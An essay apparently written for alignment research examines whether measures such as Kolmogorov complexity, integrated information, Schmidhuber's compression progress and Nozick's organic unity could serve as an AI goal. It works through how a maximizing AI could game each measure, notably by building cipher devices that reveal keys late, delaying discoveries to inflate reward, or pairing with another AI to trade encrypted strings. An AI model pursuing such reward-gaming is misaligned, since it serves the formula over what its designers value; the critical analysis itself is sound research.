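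Tononi argued that common sense is a poor guide here, as it was when people thought the Sun went around the Earth. He wanted to test the theory against facts about the brain instead. For example, the cerebellum has more than four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, but people who lose it remain conscious, and its wiring seems badly suited to integrating information. He also argued that looking at a blank wall is a rich experience, because we are aware of countless points and how they lie relative to one another. He thought a grid has the structure that such an experience requires.

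Aaronson replied that if a new thermometer gave a lower reading for boiling water than for ice, we should conclude that the thermometer is broken. He also found Tononi's standards inconsistent. If we can't rely on common sense to tell us that a grid is unconscious, we can't rely on it for the cerebellum either, which might have an experience of its own that the rest of the brain has no access to. In response to the blank wall example, he asked why looking at a rope, which is also rich in relations between points, doesn't show that a row of gates is conscious. I think the point about the cerebellum is the strongest, since it removes much of the evidence that was supposed to outweigh the counterexample of the grid.

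In the current version of the theory, Φ adds up the contributions of all the groups of units that act as wholes and of the relations among them. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, show that this sum can grow faster than exponentially with the number of units. They expect the highest values in dense lattices, like those at the back of the cerebral cortex, and trivial values in ordinary computers, whatever the computers simulate. An AI that maximized Φ would therefore build special hardware rather than simulate happy people.

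That hardware can be very plain. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies a ring of units, each of which switches on if an odd number among itself and the next two units are on. If the ring has N units, where N is at least 8 and not a multiple of 3, then

Φ ≥ 2^(N²/8) × 2^(−N) / 2N − 1

with N²/8 rounded down. This gives at least 27 million for 20 units and 1.8 × 10^46 for 40. For 100 units, it gives a number with 344 digits. (These values are not comparable with Aaronson's, because the definition is different.) They apply when all the units are on, and in that state each unit stays on forever. Mayeux also proved that the ring as a whole is more integrated than any part of it, which the theory requires before it counts a system as a single subject. A computer checked every step of both proofs.

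Mayeux takes no position on whether such a ring is conscious. If the theory is right, planets covered with these rings would contain an enormous amount of experience, though perhaps not of a kind anyone would want. If it is wrong, the planets would just be covered with lights that are always on.

### Possible repairs

The table shows how three familiar patterns score on each measure, and what a maximizer might make instead. The scores for a forest are rough estimates.

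| Measure | All zeros | Coin flips | A forest | A worthless pattern with a very high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, Kolmogorov complexity | Low | Highest | In between | Coin flips |
| Information shared by distant parts | Low | Almost none | High | Random data, copied everywhere |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | High | The result of a very long scrambling calculation |
| Sophistication | Low | Low | Low, if the laws of nature are simple | A string that no simple model fits |
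| Effective complexity | Low | Low | High | A million passwords, each on a thousand walls |
| Complexity after blurring | Low | Low | In between | Noise in large print |
| Integrated information | High, with the right wiring | Depends on the wiring | Probably low for the forest as a whole | An unchanging ring of gates |

Rewarding a middle amount of randomness would give low scores to all zeros and to coin flips, which are both dull, but it would give high scores to some other dull strings. For a string of n bits, the score could be K × (1 − K/n), which is zero at both extremes and highest when K is half of n. A string in which every second bit is 0 and the rest are coin flips gets the top score, though nobody would find it much more interesting than coin flips. Bennett concludes that complexity can't be any particular amount of order.

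Another repair is to measure change over time. Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger proposed calculating how much each point's past reveals about its future. A uniform state that never changes scores low because there is nothing to reveal, and so does a state that changes at random, because the past doesn't help predict the future. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a thoroughly mixed cup of coffee scores high if it changes very slowly, since its past reveals almost everything about its future, even though it isn't interesting. An AI could also score high by producing a random pattern that never changes.

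Blurring is the repair that comes closest to human intuition, but critics can object that someone has to choose the blur. Herrmann and Schmidhuber make a similar objection to rewarding an agent for finding uncommon things, because in a large world the results depend entirely on which differences the agent ignores. Aaronson and colleagues answer that some choices are natural. Physical influences spread from place to place, so it makes sense to average over neighboring cells rather than cells scattered across the grid. After Bennett's lecture, the physicist Wojciech Zurek said that observers who can easily communicate will agree on which ways of ignoring detail are simple. These are good answers to the charge that the measure is arbitrary, but noise made of large enough squares still scores high under any natural blur.

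A designer might therefore combine several measures, for example by multiplying depth by complexity after blurring. Coin flips would score low on depth, and Rule 110 might too. But an AI could run its scrambling calculation for a billion years and print the result in large squares, which would score high on both measures. If the designer added integrated information, the AI could put a ring of gates next to the printout. Combining measures helps only if a pattern that scores high on one must score low on another or be worth something, and the worthless patterns in the table can mostly be produced together.

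Limits on the AI's resources don't help much either. They rule out Bennett's search, and probably the highly sophisticated strings, but the other patterns in the table are easy to make, and several take far fewer resources than a forest.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to find a measure whose highest-scoring pattern, under fixed resources, is one people would recognize as worthwhile. They could look for one on a small scale by fixing a grid of a million cells and a limit on computing time, running several search programs to find the highest-scoring patterns, and showing the winners to people alongside other patterns without saying which is which. Kolmogorov complexity and depth would need computable substitutes. The searches would also have to be good enough to find the large squares and the frozen noise, since a weak search might return something pleasant only because it stopped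 early.

A single worthless winner would be enough to reject a measure as a goal, so researchers could discard most candidate measures quickly. A good winner would be weaker evidence for the measure, because a grid of a billion cells allows patterns that don't fit into a million. Researchers would have to repeat the search on increasingly large grids and check whether people still liked the winners.

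## Whether an AI could manufacture compression progress

Noise scores highest on Kolmogorov complexity, but Schmidhuber's agent would get no reward from it, because nobody can become better at compressing noise. To show that something worthless would maximize his goal, a critic needs data that look like noise at first but turn out to be simple. After hearing Schmidhuber speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky suggested a way to make such data.

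### The exchange in New York

The Summit drew more than 800 people to the 92nd Street Y in New York on October 3 and 4 (Orban, 2009, *Singularity Summit 2009*). An attendee who wrote about the event for Discover called Schmidhuber's talk "probably my favorite presentation" and found him very funny.

In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky agreed that science lets an agent compress its observations better, but said the agent would score highest by building something that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. He retold the story years later in a Stanford talk, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *AI Alignment*. He explained there that once the key is revealed, a long stream that looked random shrinks to "a single stream of 1s". Both published accounts of the exchange are his, and neither includes a reply from Schmidhuber.

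In *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky adds that the device, not the agent, generates the secret. This matters because Schmidhuber's agent stores all its actions as well as its sensory inputs. If the agent picked the key, the key would be in its history, and a competent compressor would use it to predict every bit of the stream. The stream would take almost no space to store from the start, so there would be no compression progress to make later. The device therefore has to draw the key from something the agent can't predict, such as electrical noise, and hide it until the stream is complete. The agent can know everything else, including the cipher and the fact that the message is all ones.

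### Adding up the rewards

The reward at each step is the number of bits the agent saves when its compressor improves. Let L(t) be the number of bits it needs at step t to store its whole history, including the compressor. Two things change L. First a new observation arrives, and the agent stores it with the compressor it already has, which adds a(t+1) bits. Then the compressor improves, which removes r(t+1) bits, and that is the reward. So

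L(t+1) = L(t) + a(t+1) − r(t+1)

or, rearranged,

r(t+1) = a(t+1) + L(t) − L(t+1)

If we add up the rewards for a whole life of T steps, every L between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel. Mathematicians call this telescoping. What remains is

total reward = [a(1) + a(2) + … + a(T)] − L(T) + L(0)

L(0) is the length of the agent's initial compressor, which is a constant. The total is therefore the sum of the observations' code lengths when they arrived, minus the code length of the whole history at the end, plus L(0).

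An agent would gain no net reward by forgetting a law and learning it again, because forgetting raises L by as much as relearning lowers it. This holds only if the designer counts setbacks as negative rewards. Rewarding improvements while ignoring setbacks would create an even simpler loophole than Yudkowsky's.

To maximize its total reward, the agent needs data that take as many bits as possible to encode when they arrive and as few as possible in the end. Data take the most bits on arrival when they look random. A sensible compressor can always copy an observation unchanged, so encoding an observation never takes more bits than its own length plus a few for bookkeeping. The agent therefore can't get more than about one bit of reward for each bit that reaches its sensors.

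### A terabyte of ones

Suppose the device encrypts a terabyte of ones (8 trillion bits) with a 256-bit key, and the agent already has the program for the cipher. The table compares this with other ways of filling a terabyte.

| What the agent records | Cost on arrival (bits) | Cost in the end (bits) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ones | About 50 | About 50 | Almost nothing |
| Coin flips | 8 trillion | 8 trillion | Nothing |
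| The key, then the encrypted ones | About 300 | About 300 | Almost nothing |
| The encrypted ones, then the key | 8 trillion | About 300 | 8 trillion |

The 300 bits in the last two rows are the key and the length of the stream. These rows contain the same data in a different order. If the key comes first, the agent can predict the whole stream. If the key comes last, the agent earns all but about 50 of the 8 trillion bits, which is almost the most it can earn from a terabyte. If the agent also had to learn the cipher, it might lose another 10,000 bits, but only the first time.

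Schmidhuber estimates that human senses take in about 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, the terabyte would take two and a half years to arrive and the key less than three milliseconds. The agent could be rewarded sooner if the device revealed a new key every second. Each key would take up 256 of that second's 100,000 bits, so the agent would still earn 99.7% of the maximum possible reward.

By contrast, the agent that measured falling balls earned 7,200 bits of reward, equal to 80% of the data it received over the first 1,000 measurements. Later measurements earned nothing, so after 10,000 the share has fallen to 8%. To keep earning reward, a scientist needs a new law for every new batch of data, and new laws are hard to find, whereas the device supplies a new "law" every second.

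It would also be an easy source of reward to learn about. Herrmann and Schmidhuber list three reasons why an AI finds it hard to predict what will teach it something:

- Its own progress keeps changing what is new to it.
- Finding out how much it learned from something can require a full round of training.
- It is hard to tell which of many observations produced an improvement.

None of these applies to the device. Each key is as good as the last, the agent can measure the saving almost immediately, and the saving clearly comes from the key. The key is also extremely interesting in the theory's terms, since its 256 bits simplify 8 trillion bits that the agent has already stored.

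The fault here is in the goal, and the agent isn't cheating. It leaves its reward counter alone and stores its true history in far fewer bits than before, which is exactly what the formula rewards.

An agent that maximized this goal would want more sensors, because its sensors limit how much reward it can get. Each sensor would need only a source of random keys, a cipher circuit and enough memory to hold a second of data, and the agent could cover planets with them.

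### When computing time is free

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyzes a similar objection, which Steve Rayhawk sent Looks the year before. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2n bits. The agent first stores the sequence, which takes 2n bits. After reading the seed, it can store the seed and the generator instead, which takes n bits plus a constant. This saves about n bits, and n can be arbitrarily large. Looks remarks that most people would find this progress very uninteresting.

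Whether the agent really makes progress depends on how it scores compressors. Looks shows that the objection disappears if the agent counts only length and ignores computing time. The agent can then store just the first n + 20 bits of the sequence, along with a short program that tries all 2^n seeds and keeps the one whose output begins with those bits. The 20 extra bits reduce the chance that a wrong seed also matches to about one in a million. The program then generates the rest of the sequence, so the sequence compresses to about n bits before anyone reveals the seed, and learning the seed saves almost nothing.

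Looks concludes that the seed saves at most about log n bits if the cost also includes the logarithm of the running time, as in the speed prior. Trying every seed takes about n × 2^n steps, the logarithm of which is n + log n, while the cost is about n once the agent has the seed.

This calculation seems to leave out the beginning of the sequence, which the program that tries every seed also has to store. The program needs about n bits of it, because many seeds would match a shorter piece. The table gives the full description lengths for n = 1,000, excluding the generator itself.

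| How the agent stores the 2,000 bits | Length | Logarithm of the running time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies them out | 2,000 | 11 | 2,011 |
| Stores the beginning and tries every seed | 1,020 | 1,010 | 2,030 |
| Uses the seed | 1,000 | 11 | 1,011 |

The seed saves about 1,000 bits rather than about 10, so Rayhawk's objection still holds under the speed prior. The speed prior does limit how much compression progress an agent can make by revealing one key. If a terabyte of ones is encrypted with a 256-bit key, a program that tries every key scores fewer than 300 bits worse than a program that has the key, so revealing the key would produce fewer than 300 bits of progress. But an agent could get around this limit by using a new seed for every short stretch of data, in the proportions Rayhawk chose, and would then save about half the bits in each stretch.

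Even that limit favors the theory too much, since a program that tries 2^256 keys would never finish. Schmidhuber's agent measures each compressor by running it on the stored history, so a compressor that never finishes can't count. Looks accepts this and points out that Schmidhuber designed the principle for agents with limited computing power, which can't try every seed, and for them the saving is real.

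A more powerful agent would not solve the problem for Schmidhuber. An agent with unlimited computing power would find the shortest description of everything almost as soon as it had the data, so it would hardly ever improve, and it would get very little reward from the device or from physics. An agent gets reward from science because it can't see at once what its data have in common, and the device exploits the same limitation.

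### Why a superintelligence could not guess the key

A superintelligence would have far more computing power than we do, but it still could not practically try every possible 256-bit key. There are about 10^77 of them, and erasing one bit of information at the temperature of deep space takes at least about 2.6 × 10^(−23) joules. If a computer erased only one bit for each key it tried, trying them all would take 3 × 10^54 joules, roughly the energy that 25 billion stars like the Sun give off in lifetimes of 10 billion years each.

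A quantum computer could get around this figure by finding the key in about 2^128 steps, and a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the minimum. But the agent designs the device and has no wish to break its cipher, so it can always choose one that is strong enough. Switching to a key of 1,024 bits, for example, would put the search out of reach again and use only 768 more bits per terabyte.

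Most cryptographers believe that secure ciphers exist, but nobody has proved it, and a superintelligence might find a quick way to break the ciphers we use today. If it did, it would collect a large reward for a real discovery and then look for a cipher it couldn't break. The device would stop working only if no such cipher existed.

### Weighting data by importance

Looks suggests giving each kind of data a weight in advance. Bits saved on the output of a random number generator would get zero weight, while bits saved on the contents of books or images of human faces would get full weight. He calls this weighted compression progress, and considers it less elegant but perhaps more practical. He also thinks it describes people better, since we care about faces and relationships before we learn anything from them. In his view, even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they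 are rooted in bodily experience.

This would stop the agent from watching encrypted ones, but the same trick works with faces. Suppose the agent has seen so many faces that it needs only 1,000 bits to store a new one. A device could use a 256-bit seed to generate a million faces, show them one by one, and then reveal the seed. The faces would take a billion bits to store at first, but only a few hundred once the agent had the seed. A million photographs of real people would yield far less compression progress, because no short seed generates them, so the agent would prefer the invented faces.

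The designer could lower the weight of invented faces, but would then have to explain why a portrait of a stranger counts and a portrait of a fictional character doesn't. Yudkowsky expects this kind of patching to go on for a long time, because when a designer forbids one bad option, the next-best option is often a similar one that the rule just misses. He compares hoping for a simple goal that matches our values to hoping for a 1,000-byte program that roughly reproduces *Hamlet*. Weighted compression progress avoids this problem only if people supply long, detailed weights, which would then specify most of what we value.

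Impatience may give people some protection that the formula lacks. Looks argues that people prefer immediate rewards so strongly that they spoil their own pleasures by consuming them too fast, and that they most enjoy experiences that limit the pace. This is a good observation about novels and symphonies, but it wouldn't stop the agent, because a device can release its keys at any pace.

### Rewarding only natural data

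A designer might instead reward the agent only for compressing data that nature produced, but it is hard to say which data those are. Rolling polished balls down a smooth ramp is artificial, and so is smashing protons together in a collider. A rule that excluded everything artificial would exclude most experiments and all art. If the rule allowed a collider but not a cipher machine, the designer would have to justify the difference. The obvious justification is that physicists learn something worth knowing from the collider, but that would add a human judgment about value to the rule.

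Even with natural data, the agent can manufacture progress by learning late. Suppose it will measure 10,000 falling balls in any case. If it discovers the law after 1,000 measurements, its reward is 7,200 bits. If it waits until it has all 10,000, the measurements take 90,000 bits to store before the discovery and 15,300 after it, so its reward is 74,700 bits. The agent ends up with the same data and the same law either way, but waiting gives it more than ten times the reward. A maximizer would therefore have a reason to put off understanding the world while unexplained data piled up.

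A stricter rule would reward the agent only for compressing a sealed archive, such as everything that telescopes, microscopes and libraries had recorded by the end of 2026. No device could add to the archive, and the agent would no longer gain by putting off a discovery, because the observations would already have arrived. Only the choice of archive would depend on human judgment, and it would require much less judgment than the weights do.

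I think this is the best of the repairs, because it prevents an AI from manufacturing progress. But the supply of reward is finite, and the agent would soon find the large savings science could give it. No program can tell in general whether a shorter description exists, so the agent could keep looking for the last few bits forever. Many of the patterns left to find would be things like the exact faults of a particular camera. An agent with no other goal might turn whole galaxies into computers to look for them.

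### Requiring knowledge that the agent can use again

A designer could reward compression progress only when the same discovery also helps compress data from other sources. The key to an encrypted stream would not count because it is useless for anything else, but the law of gravity would, since it applies to apples, tides and planets. This rule fits what people admire in science without referring to human tastes.

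But the agent could build several devices that look different and share a key. It could collect most of the data from each device, reveal the key, and then let each device send a little more. The key would compress the data from every device and predict what came afterwards, so it would pass the test. If the data sent after the key was revealed made up 1% of the total, the agent would lose about 1% of its reward. The designer could require more independent sources, but the agent could build those too.

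The devices fail only if reuse means usefulness for something outside the agent's control, such as curing diseases or forecasting earthquakes. Someone then has to choose the tasks, which brings in human values. Curiosity would become a means of doing those tasks, which is how Schmidhuber mostly presented it.

His simplest way of combining the two, adding the curiosity reward to the external reward, would still be unsafe in a maximizer. The agent would put each additional unit of resources wherever it produced the most reward. If a sensor pointed at a cipher machine produced more reward than a hospital, the agent would build cipher machines. To prevent this, the designer would have to limit the curiosity reward or make it shrink as the external tasks neared completion.

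Herrmann and Schmidhuber reject the most direct fix, having people filter the data. They want an AI to learn from its data, invent new problems, and learn from those in a repeating cycle, without human selection or a human-designed curriculum. They also doubt that a model of human taste would suit an AI, because an AI may learn nothing from something that teaches a person. They may be right about how to reach general intelligence, but an AI that invents its own problems is well placed to manufacture progress. They require its inventions to be both new and learnable, and an encrypted stream followed by its key meets that requirement.

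They also argue that a group of AIs that learn from one another can be regarded as one large agent producing its own data. Such a group could use the encryption trick too. Two AIs could forever send each other encrypted strings of 1s, each keeping its key secret until the end of the message. Neither would need to build a device, because the other would do the encrypting.

### Whether the progress would be worth anything

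A defender can reply that there is nothing wrong with a puzzle made only to be solved. Agatha Christie chose a murderer, disguised the clues for two hundred pages, and revealed the answer at the end. Reading the last page first spoils the book, just as receiving the key first spoils the encrypted stream. Millions of people enjoy such books, and most of us would not call their pleasure worthless. An AI would also learn some real mathematics the first time it worked out how a cipher functioned.

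This is a good answer to anyone who thinks manufactured progress is worthless by definition. But readers of detective stories also learn about jealousy, money and village life, and they would not enjoy a thousand books that differed only in a random number. The detective story also doesn't score higher than the device under the formula. A novel of 500,000 letters takes about a million bits to store. Even if the last chapter let the reader compress all the rest to nothing, the reader would save no more bits than the device supplies every ten seconds. An agent that maximized compression progress would therefore have no reason to read Christie when it could watch the device.

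Schmidhuber's papers contain a partial reply. He describes curiosity as a desire for "non-random, non-arbitrary" data with regularities the observer did not yet know. A random key is arbitrary, so he could say that he never meant to include the device. That is surely true, but the formula does not measure arbitrariness, and an agent built on it would follow the formula rather than what he meant. He had probably heard the objection again by 2010, because Looks thanks both him and Rayhawk for discussing the paper. In an overview published that year, Schmidhuber still defined the intrinsic reward as the improvement of the agent's model of its history.

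### An experiment with a cipher box

The derivation mostly settles the question for the original formula. If secure ciphers exist, a device like Yudkowsky's comes within a tiny fraction of the highest possible reward. It is still unclear how hard a real AI would optimize, and whether the formula can be repaired without people supplying the values.

A small experiment could help with both. Researchers could put a learning agent in a simulated world that contains a laboratory with hidden physical laws, a library, a noisy screen and a cipher box. The box shows a stream and then its key, whose length the agent can choose. The researchers would reward the agent only for compression progress and record where it spends its time as they give it more computing power.

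The theory makes definite predictions. Suppose the agent can try about 2^30 keys while a stream is arriving.

| Agent and key | What the stream is like for the agent | Predicted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Can't learn to use a key | Noise, even after the key arrives | Ignores the box |
| Can use keys, 20-bit key | Predictable soon after it starts | Gets bored with the box |
| Can use keys, 40-bit key | Noise until the key arrives | Stays at the box |

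An agent that could choose its key length would use keys slightly too long for it to guess, adding one bit each time its computer doubled in speed. If agents instead kept exploring the laboratory and the library even after long training, the maximum would be harder to reach in practice than the derivation suggests.

The researchers could then repeat the experiment with each repair, letting the agent build new boxes as well as use the one provided. A repair would pass if its rules made no reference to what people like and the agent still chose the laboratory over the boxes as its abilities grew. Critics would then have to find a different worthless activity that maximizes the reward. If the agent kept finding new kinds of box until the designers specified which subjects matter, that would be good evidence that the values have to come from people.

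## Whether a rich world has value if nobody experiences it

Most measures of complexity would give a forest the same score whether or not anything in it could feel. Even a measure that could not be gamed with worthless patterns would therefore leave open whether a rich world has value if nobody experiences it. Sidgwick and Moore disagreed about this more than a century ago, and no measurement could have settled it because they disagreed about what is worth measuring.

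### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick considered the lasting things people commonly call good. Apart from qualities of human beings, he found nothing that seemed good without some relation to "consciousness or feeling". He thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. He wrote that people who call beauty objective usually mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from any mind. He granted that an artist may work without thinking about who will see the result, but he thought it reasonable to pursue beauty and knowledge only as far as they make human existence happier or better.

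Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He imagined a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and another that was "simply one heap of filth". No human could ever see either. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist, and thought we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better. He admitted that nobody is likely to face this choice, but if unseen beauty has any value at all, Sidgwick's principle is false.

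The example is flawed because it has human reactions built into it. People find filth disgusting largely because it can make them ill, and a dung beetle might rank the two worlds in the opposite order. Sprigge (2000) observes in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?* that we say a painting looks good, but not that it feels good. If being beautiful is just looking good to someone, a world nobody sees can't be beautiful.

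Moore could answer that we discover beauty through our reactions, as we discover the furniture in a room through our eyes, and that neither depends on our perceiving it. This fits the philosopher Joshua Shepherd's reading that Moore thought goodness was in the world and consciousness was mainly our access to it. But we can also check for furniture by touch or with a camera, while we have no second way to check for beauty.

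Even if Moore was right, his example supports the value of beauty, not complexity. A gram of soil can hold billions of bacteria of thousands of kinds, so the heap of filth could easily be the more complex of the two worlds. An AI that maximized complexity might well choose it.

In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) gives two cases that are closer to complexity. In one, the last human being can set off a bomb that destroys all remaining life, or leave the plants and animals as they are. In the other, people can start life on a barren planet such as Mars without any sacrifice. Many people would spare the plants and animals, and some would start life on Mars. Hurka adds that it isn't self-contradictory to say that a world without minds has value, so Sidgwick can't settle the question by definition.

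However, both cases involve minds, as did the choice between a forest and bare rock. When we object to the last human's bomb, we may also be condemning the vandal's character rather than the loss.

### Moore's retreat

Moore soon gave up most of this position. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, he agreed with Sidgwick that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with the consciousness of beauty. The greatest goods he could imagine were the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful things. In *Intrinsic Value*, a chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), he wrote that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness.

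Moore still rejected Sidgwick's argument that if nothing is good without pleasure, only pleasure is good. He answered with his principle of organic unities, that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets this out as a sum, a + b + c, where a is the value of someone's admiring contemplation, b is the value of the beautiful thing by itself, and c is the extra value when the contemplation is of something real. The numbers in this table are invented.

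| World | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful, with nobody in it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| People enjoy beauty that they only imagine | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| People enjoy a world that really is beautiful | 10 | 1 | 50 | 61 |

If we set b to 0 to match Moore's later view, the last total falls only from 61 to 60. Beauty is then worth nothing by itself, but taking it away from the people who enjoy it still lowers the total by 50. Sidgwick's inference therefore fails even if his premise is true.

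For a maximizer, however, whether b is 0 or 1 could determine which worlds it makes, because a value that is negligible in one world can add up over many. Suppose it could make 100 empty worlds with the resources that one inhabited world needs. If b is 1, the empty worlds are worth 100 in total and the inhabited one is worth 61. If b is 0, the empty worlds are worth nothing, however many there are.

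In *Ethics*, Moore held that every good thing must be a complex whole with considerable variety in it, so a simple pleasure, however intense, would not be good by itself. But he thought bad and indifferent things can also be complex and conscious, which makes complexity and consciousness necessary for value but far from sufficient. He also denied that any single factor could measure value, because we can always improve a world that has plenty of one good thing by adding a different one.

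### Nozick's organic unity

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that most valuable things owe their value to a single factor, organic unity, by which he meant unity achieved across diverse material. (Moore's principle has a similar name but concerns how values add up.) Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) traces how he reached this idea, starting from rankings that many people share. We admire paintings that bring different colors and themes together, prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's because it unifies more facts, and value a human being above a worm. Nozick thought that in each case the thing we rank higher unites more diversity. He allowed that other things, such as pleasure, might be valuable too.

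Organic unity doesn't require consciousness. Kelly (2014), in *Value Monism, Richness, and Environmental Ethics*, welcomes this and argues that a rainforest makes the world better whether or not it benefits people. His version of the theory also shows how close organic unity is to compressibility.

Nozick said that increasing either diversity or unity increases organic unity if the other stays the same. Kelly objects to simply multiplying the two because the product might never change, since matching robes make a choir more unified but less varied to the same extent. He therefore multiplies the variety in the thing by the unity of the best law-like explanation of that variety. One of his examples is the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The first 1,000 numbers take about 347,000 bits to write out in binary, but a program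 of some 45 characters, or 360 bits, prints them.

Kelly's richness is very nearly what a good compressor searches for. It differs from Schmidhuber's idea of beauty, which ranks a blank canvas above every painting. A blank canvas lacks richness because it has no variety to explain, and coin flips lack it because they have no short explanation. But a pseudorandom stream has as much apparent variety as coin flips, and a short program explains all of it. An AI that maximized Kelly's richness, measured in bits, could fill the universe with such streams.

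Kelly could reply that the parts of a good work depend on one another, as a heart and a liver do, whereas someone could cut a page from the stream without harming the rest. That would improve on compressibility, but a machine could compute each page from the one before it, so removing a page would break the rule for everything after it. To exclude such a stream, the theory would need an account of which kinds of dependence matter.

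There are other objections:

- Nozick offers little evidence that our rankings really follow organic unity, and never defines it precisely.
- If organic unity measures worth, some people's lives would be worth more than others' because they unite more diverse elements. Philosophical Disquisitions gives this as a reason for doubt.
- It seems obvious that pleasure is good, but not that unity is.
- A secret police force with informers in every village and profession unites very diverse people in one purpose, and is worse for it.

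Boston Review's reviewer of *Philosophical Explanations* was "far from persuaded" that all value is organic unity, but was impressed by how hard it was to find a serious objection.

Kelly argues that we should look for a single value because we can compare love, knowledge and forests, which Kelly takes to mean that they share some property that makes them comparable. Kelly likens this to physicists finding that a few basic forces lay behind many apparent ones. But people can compare things that share no such property. For example, a concert ticket and a bag of potatoes both have a price because people trade them. Hurka finds it hard to see all values reducing to one, and thinks a theory shouldn't gain unity by ignoring values that seem compelling.

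### A society with nobody in it

Bostrom describes a harder test of organic unity than a rainforest. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagines competing software minds. A mind might save money by handing its arithmetic to a specialized program, then its planning, and then its judgment. If the minds that handed over the most did best, whole minds might gradually give way to networks of programs that traded with each other, none of them conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares the resulting society to "a Disneyland without children", with astonishing technology and a booming economy but nobody there to benefit.

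He presents this as a possibility, not a forecast, and it depends on the programs being unconscious, which nobody knows how to check. But the example is useful because such a society could be far more diverse and better integrated than ours, so it would be a great success if organic unity were all that mattered. Most people who hear the story think that something has gone terribly wrong, which is evidence that richness by itself is not what they value. A defender of richness could accept the loss and say that the society is still better than bare rock, but that is a much weaker claim than saying an AI should aim to create it.

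### Interesting to whom?

Interestingness may not avoid this problem, even though things are usually interesting to somebody. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would live for if technology had solved all their practical problems, Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from doing something boring. Advanced technology could abolish the feeling, as Peer's software does when he carves table legs. Anyone who thinks Peer is still missing something believes that interestingness is more than a state of mind.

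Schmidhuber defines interest relative to an observer, which affects how much a discovery counts. Suppose a baby saves 1,000 bits by learning that a toy still exists when it is under a blanket. If a million babies learn this, the total is a billion bits if we count what each one learns, but 1,000 bits if we count only what is new to the world. An AI would have a reason to create many learners only under the first method.

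Someone could also say that a thing is interesting if it would interest an observer, whether or not there is one. A planet full of fossils would then be interesting even if nobody ever landed there. But this definition brings back Moore's question of whether a world nobody sees can have value. It also leaves open whose interest counts, since the fossils might interest a geologist but few other people.

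A model trained to predict how interesting people would find something has the same gap. It would give a play the same score whether the theater was full or empty, so an AI that maximized the score could stage excellent plays forever with no audience.

### Does compression produce consciousness?

If every capable learner were conscious, a curious AI could never leave the universe entirely empty. Schmidhuber gives an argument that would support this:

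1. An agent that compresses its history creates short internal codes for whatever keeps recurring, such as daylight.
2. One thing is involved in everything the agent does and senses, namely the agent itself.
3. To store its history efficiently, the agent will therefore create a code for itself.
4. Whenever that code is in active use, we could call the agent self-aware or conscious.

He thinks this explanation is much simpler than its rivals and leaves out nothing essential.

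The first three steps are plausible for a robot with a body. Suppose the robot's arm appears in 10,000 frames of video and takes 1,000 bits to describe each time, or 10 million bits in all. A model of the arm might take 5,000 bits. The robot has already stored its commands to the arm, so it can predict where the arm will be and needs perhaps 20 bits per frame to correct errors. The total is 205,000 bits, a saving of about 98%. The robot would also learn that the arm, unlike most objects, moves when the robot commands it to.

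Modelling itself helps an agent compress its history much less if it hardly appears in that history. An AI that spent its time in front of Yudkowsky's encryption device would do little but watch. It would not need a model of itself to compress the stream, though it might need one to manage its factories. The worlds that score highest on compression progress may therefore be those where a learner has least reason to represent itself.

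The fourth step is much weaker. A map on a phone has a blue dot that stands for the phone, and the software uses the dot constantly, but few people think the phone is conscious. Schmidhuber could require that the agent learn the code for itself and use it in all its predictions. That would exclude the phone but wouldn't explain why a learned code should come with any feeling.

A code for oneself may not be necessary for experience either. People who take large doses of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, sometimes report that their sense of self disappeared while their experience remained vivid. Those reports come from memory, and the code might have been active without their noticing. But if they are accurate, people can have experiences without representing themselves.

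### One learner is enough

Even if Schmidhuber is right that every good compressor is conscious, his agent receives reward only for compressing its own history. Other minds matter to it only as sources of data. A universe with one learner and many encryption devices would satisfy the goal almost perfectly, and the agent would have no reason to create a second learner unless that increased its own reward.

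The learner might also enjoy nothing, because its reward is a number that affects what it does next, and a high number need not be pleasant. In people, learning often feels good, and Schmidhuber takes that feeling to be the same kind of reward. That gives some reason to think a machine might enjoy learning too, but it could meet the formula's goal without enjoying anything. A conscious agent with no feelings would have no value by Moore's later standard, and presumably none by Sidgwick's, since nothing about its consciousness would be desirable.

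Moore would still object if the learner enjoyed every key. In *Intrinsic Value*, he compares a drunkard who takes intense pleasure in breaking crockery with a man who fully appreciates *King Lear*. He thought it absurd to call their states of mind equally valuable just because they felt equal pleasure. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would disagree, but would still want the AI to aim at pleasure directly and create many minds that felt it.

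| Goal | Minds that it needs | Whether they must enjoy anything |
|---|---|---|
| A complex world | None | No |
| Organic unity | None | No |
| Compression progress | One learner | No |
| A high score from a learned judge of interest | None, once someone has trained the judge | No |
| Integrated information | As much consciousness as possible, if the theory is right | No |
| A larger scope and scale of consciousness | Many minds of many kinds | No |

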